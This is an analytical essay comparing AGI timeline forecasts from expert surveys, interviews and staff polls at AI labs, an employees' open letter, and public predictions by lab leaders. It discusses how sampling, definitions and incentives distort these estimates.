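LEAP asked directly about AGI in its eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

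A footnote defines AGI differently, as beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a higher standard than the 90th percentile. The fuller definition is probably closer to what panellists read, but the difference adds some uncertainty about what they were forecasting.

The question had two parts. Panellists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. They then said when this would happen, *assuming* that it did. The median expert gave an 80% probability and a 50% year of 2050, but that year applies only if AGI arrives before 2100. Multiplying the later answers by 80% gives an overall forecast:

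| By | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057, halfway between the entries for 2050 and 2065, if it rises in a straight line between them. This is approximate because the true curve is unlikely to be straight, and the median answers to the two parts may come from different people. But an article that gave 2050 as the experts' 50% year would make their timeline look about seven years too short.

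The difference matters even more when comparing groups. Suppose lab staff give AGI a 95% chance of arriving before 2100 and academics give it 60%, but both groups' conditional answers match the table. Both groups would then have the same headline year of 2050, even though their overall 50% years would be about 2052 for lab staff and 2077 for academics.

The panel's date of 2057 is surprisingly late compared with the AI Impacts result, in which published researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2042. HLMI includes physical tasks and requires machines to be cheaper than people. The LEAP experts also answered about 16 months later, after a period of rapid progress. One would expect these differences to give LEAP the earlier date.

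The samples and methods probably explain some of this. Economists and policy researchers make up more than half of LEAP's experts, and the institute reports medians, while AI Impacts averages probability curves. The LEAP question also required a majority of the panel to agree that AGI existed, which could happen years after AGI arrived. Its definition covers every non-physical occupation, and the AI Impacts experiments found much later dates for automating all occupations than for automating all tasks. LEAP's date falls between the dates for HLMI (2042) and full automation of labour (2098), as one might expect from a definition that mentions both occupations and tasks.

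The choice of panel can therefore greatly change the apparent gap between lab leaders and experts. Published researchers in the AI Impacts survey expected AGI 15 years later than a forecast of 2027, and the LEAP experts expected it 30 years later. At least part of the 15-year difference between the two panels must come from differences in the definition, the method and the mix of professions.

The institute's summary of the survey gives a single set of AGI dates for all the experts together, so it can't show whether industry employees expect AGI sooner than computer scientists do, or whether staff at leading labs expect it sooner than the rest of industry. A breakdown would need to report each group's probability of AGI before 2100 as well as its conditional dates. Even then, the survey included so few lab staff that any gap would be uncertain unless it were very large.

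Many of the same people had also answered in 2025, so the survey provides evidence about changing opinions that the AI Impacts surveys can't. Both times, LEAP asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among experts who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in about nine months. Superforecasters' average rose more, from 7.50 to 7.89.

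These increases can't come from new people joining the panel. Part of the trend towards shorter timelines in other surveys may likewise reflect people changing their minds. But the shift in this panel was small, and most participants stayed within one point of their original answer. The increases were also in estimates of AI's effect on society, which people could raise without changing when they expect AGI.

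### Economists and AI company employees on the economy

A second study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), addresses some of LEAP's weaknesses. It surveyed academic economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the general public. It recruited the company employees from the organisations that build frontier models, so this group is closer to lab staff than LEAP's broad industry category.

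The researchers reused the idea of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, but asked each person for the probability of each scenario to avoid confusing a probability with a share of votes. Respondents then forecast economic growth, employment and inequality, first overall and then assuming each scenario had happened. The conditional forecasts show whether an economist who expects modest growth doubts that AI will advance quickly or expects highly capable AI to have little effect on the economy.

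All five groups expected substantial advances in AI capabilities by 2030. The average economist gave a 61.4% probability to moderate or rapid progress, so it is hard to say that economists simply don't believe in AI progress. However, the slow scenario was again quite ambitious, which may have encouraged higher estimates.

The groups' economic forecasts were similar too. Karger and colleagues report that the median respondent in each group expected the US economy to grow 2.5% a year, compared with about 2% in typical official and private medium-term forecasts. Differences between groups were small compared with disagreement within them. Experts disagreed about long-run economic outcomes mostly because they had different views of how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less because they had different views of how fast AI would advance.

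Similar growth forecasts are poor evidence of similar timelines. Economists expected annual growth of only 3.5% under the rapid scenario. If everyone agreed on that figure and expected 2.3% growth otherwise, a group that gave rapid progress a 15% chance should forecast average growth of about 2.5%, and a group that gave it a 40% chance should forecast about 2.8%. Their large disagreement about AI would change the forecast by only 0.3 percentage points, a difference that other influences on the economy could easily obscure.

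A gap can also be large in years but small compared with the disagreement inside each group. Suppose a panel has equal numbers of lab staff and others, and lab staff expect AGI seven years sooner on average, with a standard deviation of 15 years inside each group. The difference between the groups would account for only about 5% of the total variation, and a reader who saw only that percentage might wrongly conclude that where people work hardly matters.

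LEAP has since adopted the same conditional approach. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, experts forecast annual deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 at 500,000 if AI progress is rapid and 1.65 million if it is slow. Such questions are useful for studying AI's effects but of little use for studying timelines, because all respondents assume the same rate of progress.

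The part of Karger and colleagues' study most relevant to timelines is the probability each group gives to rapid progress by 2030. Comparing AI company employees with economists on that question doesn't show how they differ from AI researchers outside the labs, which is the comparison people usually have in mind. The study had no separate group of academic computer scientists. LEAP does, but its panel includes only 20 people from the five leading companies.

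## Polls and interviews of lab staff

A panel needs well over a hundred lab employees to detect a modest gap, but a few long conversations can show why people at the labs think as they do. For an interview study published in March 2026, Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers to discuss the automation of AI research, and 25 agreed to an anonymous interview of 40 to 60 minutes.

Seven of the 25 participants worked at a frontier lab, which the study defined as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Four more used to work at one. Nine were at universities (three professors, a postdoctoral fellow and five doctoral students), three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at non-profits.

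The interviewers found seven participants by searching Google Scholar for phrases such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion". Eight came from workshops on subjects such as self-improving models, held at two machine-learning conferences. The other ten came through recommendations from earlier participants and through contacts made at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

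### What the interviews found about timing

None of the 14 core questions asked when AGI would arrive, so the study doesn't give the year by which either group saw a 50% chance of AGI. The interviewers asked how AI would speed up AI research, what milestones to watch for, and whether to expect an intelligence explosion. They defined an intelligence explosion as AI building better AI, which builds still better AI, until the process needs no human help.

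A few participants mentioned dates anyway. One lab researcher assumed that the time horizon of the best models, the length of task they complete half the time, would keep doubling every four months, and thought models might need another five doublings to reach 40-hour tasks. That would take 20 months from the time of the interview, until spring 2027.

A doctoral student at Stanford doubted that current language models could produce ideas that change a whole field, but expected AI to make substantial contributions to AI research, such as much more efficient training methods, within one or two years. So an academic can be sceptical about an intelligence explosion and still expect a milestone on the way to it soon.

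The two groups differed more clearly on how hard it would be to automate AI research. Most of the lab researchers saw a fairly clear path to it through steady improvement. The academics were more divided, and several thought major obstacles remained. The four former lab employees had mixed views, although they too had worked with unreleased models.

Views did not divide neatly by employer, though. One professor saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work, while one lab researcher expected self-improvement to begin gradually rather than suddenly. In 16 of the 25 interviews, participants doubted explosive growth on technical grounds. Only nine participants were academics, so at least seven of the doubters worked outside universities. Two people clearly dismissed the possibility of AI improving itself without help.

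The participants also gave reasons for the divide. A former lab researcher said that people inside the labs had watched one sceptical argument after another fail over several years. Others said that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for the labs. Sceptics pointed out that labs have an incentive to exaggerate because they answer to investors. One lab researcher said academics avoid the subject of AGI for fear of losing funding, and a doctoral student said that raising it risks looking like "a bit of a crackpot".

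If lab employees feel free to voice short timelines and academics feel they must hide them, the two groups' public statements will differ more than their actual views do. An anonymous survey would reduce that error.

Field and colleagues also heard that few people in China believe in intelligence explosions. A professor there described its AI companies as focused on applications and making money. This fits poorly with the AI Impacts result that researchers educated in Asia expect HLMI sooner than others. Both can be true, since HLMI doesn't require an intelligence explosion, but the professor's impression is only hearsay about a very large group.

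### How far 25 interviews can go

Seven lab researchers are too few to establish what most lab researchers think, let alone to give a reliable date. If six of the seven had said that the path to automated AI research was clear, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to nearly 100%, even if the interviewers had picked the seven at random from all lab researchers.

The seven were also not a random sample, because the interviewers had looked for people interested in self-improving AI. All of them reported regular discussions of the subject at work, but an engineer who works on chatbot speed and never thinks about intelligence explosions was unlikely to be invited.

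Recruitment may have skewed the academic sample just as much. A professor who has written about self-improving AI probably takes it more seriously than a typical colleague, so the real gap could be wider than the one in the interviews. However, the interviewers deliberately included contrarians, which could have exaggerated the disagreement.

The counts of who held which view may also be unreliable. Field and colleagues used the language model Claude to sort the transcripts into categories, and the sample prompt they published includes each participant's type of organisation. If Claude associates labs with confidence and universities with doubt, it could have sorted ambiguous answers accordingly. Hiding the affiliation would have removed this risk. One author developed the other categories alone, so there is no check on whether a second reader would have sorted the material the same way.

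Two earlier interview studies were smaller. Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*. Six predicted that an AI able to solve certain tests of research skill could automate a significant part of their field's work, but this prediction included no dates for either development. Leibowich, Jurkovic and Davidson interviewed five people for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, mainly about what would slow progress once AI did the research.

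Interviews like these are good for discovering arguments and finding out what people mean by their words, so they are a sensible first step towards a survey.

### A vote at OpenAI

*The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI’s Bid to Save the World* (Hao, 2020), an article in *MIT Technology Review*, described an annual vote among OpenAI staff on when AGI would arrive. Half the staff thought it likely within 15 years, or by about 2035, though their estimates varied widely.

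A few months earlier, in the survey by Zhang and colleagues, the combined forecast of published researchers was a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2060. Taken at face value, the two results suggest that OpenAI's staff expected it 25 years sooner.

Much of that difference could come from how the question was asked. Hao gives neither the number of voters nor the wording of the ballot, so it is unclear what the staff counted as AGI. If the ballot asked for a year, that form of question probably produced earlier dates by itself. Among the researchers Zhang and colleagues surveyed, it shortened the expected wait by 57%. Those researchers' combined wait was about 40 years. If that figure is the geometric mean of the answers to the two forms of the question, researchers asked for a year would have said about 26 years, and the gap would be 11 years instead of 25.

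A wait of 15 years is about 40% shorter than one of 26. This is close to the 50% difference that Gruetzemacher and colleagues found in 2018 between people at an event on human-level AI and people at mainstream conferences. A similar gap is plausible because someone who joined OpenAI in 2020 was choosing a small company founded to build AGI. It is less clear that the gap would be similar for the thousands who have joined since.

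According to Hao, staff saw the vote mostly as a fun way to bond. A person who expects AGI in 60 years might well give an earlier date there than in a confidential survey, and a new employee might copy a respected colleague. The vote is still the most direct evidence of lab staff's timelines from that period, but it is nearly seven years old and covers one company.

### Anthropic's surveys about its current models

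Anthropic has surveyed its staff more recently, but about what its models can do now. With each major model, it publishes a system card, a long document on the model's abilities and risks. A survey of how staff used the model appears as early as the May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 also has a section on a staff survey.

Anthropic uses staff surveys to judge whether a model could do the job of an entry-level researcher or engineer, a grade it calls L4. It surveyed 16 employees about Claude Opus 4.6, which was released in February 2026. The main question was whether the model could be a "drop-in replacement" for an L4 within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and surrounding software.

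Five of the 16 initially chose something other than the lowest option, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had either misunderstood the threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. After these conversations, 15 people were in the lowest category, and one had never directly answered the question.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) identifies several problems with this procedure. Employees who put the chance at 1% had to choose the same answer as those who put it at 49%. Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, so any error in the other direction stayed in the data. Staff could read in the survey's title and introduction that it would help decide whether stricter safety rules applied, and a heading above the main question referred to capabilities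 "that we don't expect to see" within three months.

METR agreed with Anthropic that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but based this conclusion on evidence other than the survey. It considered the survey weak evidence, partly because its own experiments on programmers' productivity had made it sceptical that people can judge how AI affects their work.

In April 2026, Anthropic repeated the exercise with 18 employees for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Another four gave it a 50% chance of being able to do so after three months of work on the surrounding software. Anthropic held no clarifying conversations this time, but suspected that such conversations would have lowered the numbers again.

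| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Employees surveyed | 16 | 18 |
| Thought replacement at least about 50% likely, now or within three months | 5 at first, none confirmed after follow-up | 5, with no follow-up |
| Asked when AGI would arrive | No | No |

The first-round shares were almost the same (31% and 28%), although Mythos Preview was the stronger model. With so few respondents, the similarity could easily be chance. It could also mean that the answers depended mostly on how each person imagined an entry-level colleague. A few clarifying messages changed the first result by more than the three-point gap between the two first-round shares.

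Anthropic described the Mythos results as consistent with the model being unable to replace an L4. In *Claude Mythos The System Card*, the blogger Zvi objected that consistency was the wrong test, since the results did not rule out the opposite either. His objection is fair for the three-month question. But 17 of the 18 employees did not think the model could already do the job, which is some evidence that it couldn't, even in a small sample.

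None of these answers gives a timeline for AGI. An employee who thinks a model won't replace a junior colleague within three months may expect one to do so in six months or in thirty years. A "yes" is more informative, because someone who expects automated junior researchers that soon presumably expects senior ones fairly soon too. But even that person might think HLMI is far away.

Lab staff see new models before anyone else, but their first impressions can be too favourable. In a separate survey, technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic calculated that overall progress had sped up by less than a factor of two, since researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In the first weeks of use, some staff credited the model with major research contributions, but when Anthropic investigated, each proved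 smaller than it had first seemed or different in kind.

By July 2026 this kind of evidence had become scarcer. The section on AI research in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 contains no staff survey. Anthropic judged that the model was not close to replacing its researchers and engineers, based on everyday use and on internal measures that it mostly keeps private "for competitive reasons".

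### What the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" agreed to

Far more employees took a public position on 28 July 2026, in the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing AI development, in case that becomes necessary. A copy of the list saved that evening has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). The next day, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported a higher total.

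The letter's only statement about timing is that the "world's leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research." This attributes a belief to companies, qualifies it with "could", and gives no year. It is also about automating AI research, which might happen long or shortly before AGI. The signatories add that automation's effect on the pace of progress is hard to predict.

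Some readers have overstated the letter's claim. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, interpreted it as saying that the companies *are* close to *fully* automating AI research, but the claim in the letter includes neither "are" nor "fully". In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi thought it was unmistakable that many lab employees expect automated research to accelerate soon and are terrified of what might follow. That is probably true of many employees, but a person could sign the letter without having that expectation or fear.

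A signature doesn't show how soon the signer expects automated AI research. Someone who gives it a 10% chance within three years could sign as a precaution, and a colleague who gives it a 90% chance could sign the same text. The years by which they consider it 50% likely might be decades apart.

Only 70 of the first 1,134 signatories added comments, and these vary in the same way. Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that he did not know whether or when a slowdown would be needed. His colleague Jason Wolfe noted that many experts consider an intelligence explosion *plausible* within two years. Geoff Penington, also at OpenAI, wrote that he had once wished big gains in training were easier to find and now half wished they were harder. His remark is evidence of how fast progress feels from inside a lab, but it isn't a forecast.

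The number of signatures can't even show how many employees have short timelines. Andrew Trask, whose figures Zvi reproduces, compared the list with headcounts from LinkedIn:

| Company | Share who signed | Staff on LinkedIn | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google, including DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |

About 4% of staff at the three companies had signed, a share that could arise whether short timelines are common or rare among them. If 30% of staff have short timelines, and 10% of that group and 2% of everyone else sign, the overall share is 4.4%. The share is also 4.4% if only 5% of staff have short timelines and half of that group sign, along with 2% of everyone else.

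The difference between companies is just as ambiguous. Anthropic's staff were three times as likely to sign as OpenAI's. They may expect faster progress, worry more about the same progress, or have heard about the letter from more colleagues. Both companies endorsed it, but Anthropic's chief executive signed it personally, which could have made signing feel safer or more expected. Because he and other executives signed, the list also mixes lab leaders with lab staff. It includes Clark, the Anthropic co-founder, and, according to his newsletter, the head of Safe Superintelligence.

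The letter shows that concern about fast progress extends well beyond a few outspoken employees. More than a thousand people probably wouldn't have asked for a way to slow automated AI research if nearly all of them thought it was a century away. This is evidence that executives aren't the only ones who talk about short timelines, but it doesn't show whether lab staff expect AGI sooner than professors do, because professors weren't invited to sign.

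### Why a proper survey is hard

A pollster would first need a list of lab staff to ask them about HLMI. AI Impacts can collect authors' names from conference papers, but labs don't publish staff directories. A list drawn from LinkedIn would leave out staff without profiles and mix researchers with lawyers and sales staff. Without a list, pollsters can't calculate a response rate or compare those who answered with those who didn't, so they can't tell how large any bias is.

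The usual alternative is to ask participants to recommend others. People tend to recommend friends, and the participants interviewed by Field and colleagues generally reported that their colleagues thought much as they did. This makes a sample less informative than its size suggests. For example, if a survey reaches 200 people in twenty groups of ten friends, and answers within each group have a correlation of 0.3, it provides about as much information as a survey of 54 unconnected people. The resulting estimate of when AGI will arrive could be too early or too late, depending on where the chains of recommendations began.

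Confidentiality would keep some of the best-informed staff from answering polls and interview questions. In 2020, OpenAI was already making employees sign non-disclosure agreements and forbidding them to talk to the press, according to *OpenAI Under Fire*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. In June 2024, current and former lab employees published a letter asking companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements to prevent criticism about risks, according to AI for Less Suffering. Even METR, which reviewed Anthropic's risk report at the company's invitation, had to sign a non-disclosure agreement and let Anthropic veto publication, though Anthropic did not use the veto.

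Staff who know that an unreleased model is unexpectedly good, or that a large training run has failed, may decline to give a date. Without their answers, the survey's 50% year will be too late in the first case and too early in the second. A company that can veto publication might also block results that would embarrass it.

Money could also influence answers in either direction. Many lab employees own shares in their company, which are worth more if investors expect AGI soon, so they have a reason to state an early date in public and perhaps to believe it. In Anthropic's surveys the incentive ran the other way, because answers that made the model look more capable could have led to stricter rules and a delayed release. The bias therefore depends on how respondents expect their answers to be used. An outside organisation that promised anonymity and published only group results would weaken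 both incentives, but it couldn't change beliefs that respondents already held partly because those beliefs suited them.

Self-selection would probably bias the results toward an earlier date for AGI than lab staff as a whole expect. Suppose 40% of staff expect AGI by 2030, and those who do are three times as likely as their colleagues to answer a survey about it. They would then make up 67% of respondents, so a minority view would look like a majority view. The same applies to employees who give interviews or sign letters.

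If people who expect AGI soon are more likely to take jobs at labs, an accurate survey of lab staff should find early dates. This would help explain the gap between lab staff and other AI researchers. But if staff who expect AGI soon are also more likely to answer the survey, the results would exaggerate the gap.

The labs could easily overcome the first obstacle, because they know who works for them. They could let an outside organisation draw a random sample of their researchers, ask them the AI Impacts questions in both forms, and ask university researchers the same questions in the same month. If 200 people in each group answered and each group's forecast dates had a standard deviation of 15 years, the survey would measure the difference between the group averages to within about three years. No lab appears to have agreed to this.

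## Public forecasts by lab leaders

Because nobody has properly surveyed lab staff, articles about what "the labs" expect usually quote the people who run them. Murphy and colleagues presented several of these statements alongside LEAP's results but warned that the two were not directly comparable. The table adds later statements by the same people, a forecast by Clark in *Import AI 455* (2026), and a target that OpenAI published in *Research acceleration* (2026).

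| Speaker | Date | Event | When | Probability given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI | December 2024 | AI smarter than all humans combined | By 2030 | "~100%" |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2025 | AI better than almost all humans at almost all things | 2026 or 2027 | None |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | January 2025 | AGI | Before January 2029 | "Probably" |
| Anthropic | March 2025 | "Powerful AI", equal to Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines | As soon as late 2026 or 2027 | None |
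| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | August 2025 | AGI with all human cognitive abilities | 2030 to 2035 | None ("maybe") |
| Amodei | January 2026 | Powerful AI | Possibly about 2028 | None |
| Jack Clark, Anthropic | May 2026 | AI able to build its successor without people | End of 2027; end of 2028 | 30%; 60% or more |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 | None (a target) |
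| Hassabis | October 2026 | AGI | 2028 or 2029 | None |
| Altman | December 2026 | What people expect AI to do has "totally changed" | End of 2027 | None |

Hassabis first forecast five to ten years and later two to three years, which the table shows as dates. Amodei's January 2026 entry comes from Semafor's summary of an essay in which he argued that powerful AI could be two years away.

### Probabilities, guesses and targets

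Clark's forecast is the only one in the table that gives a year in which the probability reaches 50%. If the probability rises steadily from 30% at the end of 2027 to 60% a year later, it passes 50% around the end of August 2028. Clark thinks that if the event hasn't happened by the end of 2028, current methods have some fundamental deficiency that people will have to fix.

Clark's definition of the event is still somewhat loose. Near the start of the essay, he describes a system that "could plausibly" build its own successor, and near the end, a frontier model that *can* train one. People could disagree about whether a model meets the first standard long before anyone demonstrates the second. Clark also thinks most AI research consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, so a system without original ideas could still improve itself, only more slowly.

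Musk also gave a number, but he didn't say how to measure the combined intelligence of all humans. He went further in August 2025, when a user predicted that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030 and he told them, "Your estimates are about right." That is a stronger claim than full automation of labour, because it requires employers to have adopted the machines.

Altman's "probably" presumably meant a chance above 50%, which would put his 50% year no later than January 2029. It is less clear what he expected by then. According to Time, he called AGI "a very sloppy term" in the same interview, and OpenAI has historically defined it as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. VentureBeat (2025) quotes another company definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". A system that did most office work better than people might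 meet the first definition but not the second.

In his most recent statement, reported in Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026), Altman said that OpenAI's next models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, and that expectations of AI would have changed completely by the end of 2027. Neither prediction includes an event that anyone could check, and a person could agree with both and still not expect AGI until 2050.

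Anthropic expressed three degrees of confidence about when powerful AI would arrive in a policy submission and the accompanying announcement. In the submission to the White House's science office, Anthropic (2025) wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". In the announcement, it wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". In the submission's introduction, it stated without qualification that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which means by January 2029.

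All three sentences could reflect a single forecast, such as a 20% chance of powerful AI by the end of 2026, 55% by spring 2027 and 95% by January 2029. But a reader who saw only the "as soon as" sentence couldn't tell whether Anthropic put the chance at 10% or 60%. Murphy and colleagues also made the claim sound more certain by dropping the "could" and summarising the submission as anticipating that such systems *will* exist by 2027.

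Some accounts of Amodei's Davos forecast of 2026 or 2027 omit a similar qualification. Windows Central quotes him telling the *Wall Street Journal* there, "I don't know if it'll be 2027". He thought it could plausibly take longer, though not much longer. He also said that AI would surpass all humans at everything, "even robotics", only eventually, so the forecast was probably about mental work.

OpenAI's March 2028 date is a target, which the company could sincerely set even if it expected to miss it. A manager who thinks a project has a 30% chance of finishing by March may still set a March deadline because a later one would slow everyone down. OpenAI gave no probability, so the date shows that the company is aiming for this goal and considers it possible. Clark quotes OpenAI's earlier target of an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026, which OpenAI says it met by its own measurements.

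### Leaders who disagree with each other

In 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, forecast AGI between 2030 and 2035, while Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, forecast it by 2027. Their forecasts were at least three years apart, though both men could see unreleased models and had staff who measured how fast those models were improving.

Part of the difference may come from their definitions. Hassabis wants a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities and has proposed a test that most Nobel Prize winners would presumably fail. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) describes a version in which developers would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026) describes a version that uses knowledge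 up to 1901 and Einstein's discoveries of 1905.

The two men's forecasts have since moved much closer together. Hassabis brought his forward to 2028 or 2029, while Amodei pushed his back from 2026 or 2027 to possibly 2028. It is uncertain how Hassabis's forecasts changed over time, because news outlets disagree about what he said earlier in 2026, as The Free Press Journal notes.

Other senior figures have been more doubtful. *Time* quotes Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, saying that categorical declarations about reaching AGI on today's hardware felt "ungrounded" to him. *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in early 2025 that scaling up language models would not produce human-level AI. Neither gave a date, which is one reason lists of leaders' timelines tend to omit people like them.

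### The case that the forecasts are marketing

Barfield reports that many researchers regard the leaders' claims as marketing spin. One of them, Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, argues that companies have made huge investments that "have to pay off". He thinks their warnings are also part of the sales pitch. He argues that when companies say their technology is so dangerous that only they can be trusted to operate it, they make everyone else dependent on them.

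Altman has a clear financial motive to forecast that AGI will arrive soon. At the time of his January 2025 forecast, Time reported that OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a year, had projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026 and did not expect a profit until 2029. Investors would be unlikely to fund losses on that scale if they expected only a slightly better chatbot. Altman made his December 2026 remarks on stage with the head of Amazon Web Services, at an event where the two companies announced an expanded partnership.

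Predicting an early date for powerful AI can also help a company get what it wants from government. In its March 2025 submission, Anthropic asked for tighter controls on chip exports, which would slow its Chinese competitors, and for 50 gigawatts of new power for the AI industry by 2027. It also proposed giving nearly every federal worker an AI assistant. These requests seem more urgent if powerful AI is two years away. However, Anthropic also wrote that the government should require developers like itself to test their systems if evidence showed critical national security risks, which would add to its costs.

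Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that Hassabis acknowledged a different motive for some of his urgent language, which was to make governments, economists and the public take AI more seriously. His remark shows that at least one lab leader chooses his words partly for their effect. He did not admit to exaggerating his dates, however, and someone who sincerely expected AGI in 2029 would have good reason to sound urgent.

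### How good the replies are

Defenders of the leaders, including 80,000 Hours, point out that the leaders see unreleased models. This could justify some difference between their forecasts and those of outsiders, but the advantage doesn't last long, because labs usually release a model within months of finishing it. By 2026, outsiders had used whatever Amodei could have been testing in January 2025. The disagreement between Hassabis and Amodei also suggests that forecasts depend heavily on judgement even with access to new models.

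Clark writes that his reasoning comes mainly from published papers and released products, and he doesn't claim to rely on inside knowledge. Readers can therefore check it, and he gives them some of the evidence they need. On one test of whether AI systems can improve small language models by further training, the best scored 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for versions that human researchers had trained. He also writes that AI has not produced a more impressive insight in the ten years since DeepMind's AlphaGo played "Move 37", and he counts this as weak evidence against his view. He would probably have left these points out if he were writing purely to impress investors.

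A second reply is that some leaders have asked for AI development to slow down, which seems an unlikely way to promote it. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic was urging an industrywide pause, and Amodei and Clark signed the July letter calling for ways to slow AI development if necessary. Amodei has also warned that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years.

This reply is weaker against Kersting's argument, because he expects a company to advertise its product as dangerous. Fortune also noted that Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation of almost $1 trillion. A company has little to lose by asking for a pause that applies to everyone if its competitors are unlikely to agree, and if they did agree, the pause would stop them from catching up.

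A chief executive's call for a pause is stronger evidence of sincerity if mere promoters would rarely make one. Suppose a reader initially thinks an executive is equally likely to be sincere or promoting, and believes that 30% of sincere executives would call for a pause. If 15% of promoters would do the same, the call raises the probability of sincerity from 50% to 67%. If 25% of promoters would, the probability rises to only 55%.

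Executives also don't always seem to promote the earliest date they can. *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Altman tried to calm the excitement in January 2025, when rumours spread that OpenAI had secretly achieved AGI. A month earlier, he had said that AGI would matter much less than people think. These remarks suggest that he doesn't hype AGI at every opportunity, although a careful promoter would also want to avoid promising something the next product couldn't deliver.

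### What would separate belief from promotion

Private documents would be better evidence than more interviews of whether lab leaders believe their public forecasts, since both a believer and a promoter would give interviewers early dates. If a chief executive told journalists 2028 while the company was confidentially planning for people to still do most of its research in 2035, that would be strong evidence of promotion. Matching dates in emails and board papers would suggest sincerity, particularly if the writers never expected outsiders to read them.

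Spending is harder to interpret. A lab that expects AGI soon should buy as many chips as it can, but so should one that only expects high demand for chatbots. Preparations that make sense only if AI is about to advance very quickly would be more informative. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes a plan by Anthropic's research institute for a "fire drill" to test how company leaders and governments would handle an intelligence explosion, and comments that labs don't plan such drills for problems they think are decades away. Axios also calls the announcement "a positioning play". Publishing a plan takes little effort, so it would be stronger evidence if senior executives had spent several days on the exercise.

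A researcher could also collect every dated forecast by each leader and check when the forecasts change. It would support Kersting if the predicted dates moved closer just before funding rounds, and the leaders if they moved in either direction after surprising test results. Large bets at fixed odds would give executives a reason to state their real probabilities, though someone with billions of dollars in company shares might accept losing a million to keep the share price up.

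Even sincere forecasts could be too early if the people who join the labs are optimists. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University told Barfield that this was probably the case.

### Why leaders can't stand in for staff

Ó hÉigeartaigh's explanation applies most strongly to founders. They staked their careers on general AI when far fewer people took it seriously, so they would likely expect AGI sooner than the people they hired.

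These forecasts also come from very few people. Musk, Amodei, Altman and Hassabis have all given dates of 2030 or earlier in their latest or best-known forecasts. They are not a random sample of everyone at their companies, but even if they were, four out of four would be compatible with as few as 40% of staff expecting the same.

Reporters then choose the most striking of the leaders' forecasts. If ten executives each named the year by which they give AGI a 50% chance of arriving, and their answers averaged 2035 with a standard deviation of five years, the earliest answer would typically be around 2027. That answer would be the most likely to make the news. A reader who took it as the view of the labs would place even the executives' average about eight years too early.

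The same thing happens to a single person's forecast. When Hassabis gave a range of two to three years, the Tom's Guide headline said "by 2028" and The Free Press Journal's said "within three years". Fame makes this worse, because well-known lab leaders get more attention than an engineer who thinks AGI will take another twenty years. In a World Economic Forum programme about a conversation between Hassabis and Amodei at Davos, the session's chair compared it to a meeting of the Beatles and the Rolling Stones.

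If leaders' forecasts reflected those of their employees, Google DeepMind's staff in 2025 should have expected AGI at least three years later than Anthropic's staff did. No survey has tested this. Employees may well adopt their chief executive's dates after hearing them in company meetings, but they may also discount them because they spend their time fixing the models' mistakes.

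## Forecasting platforms, superforecasters and track records

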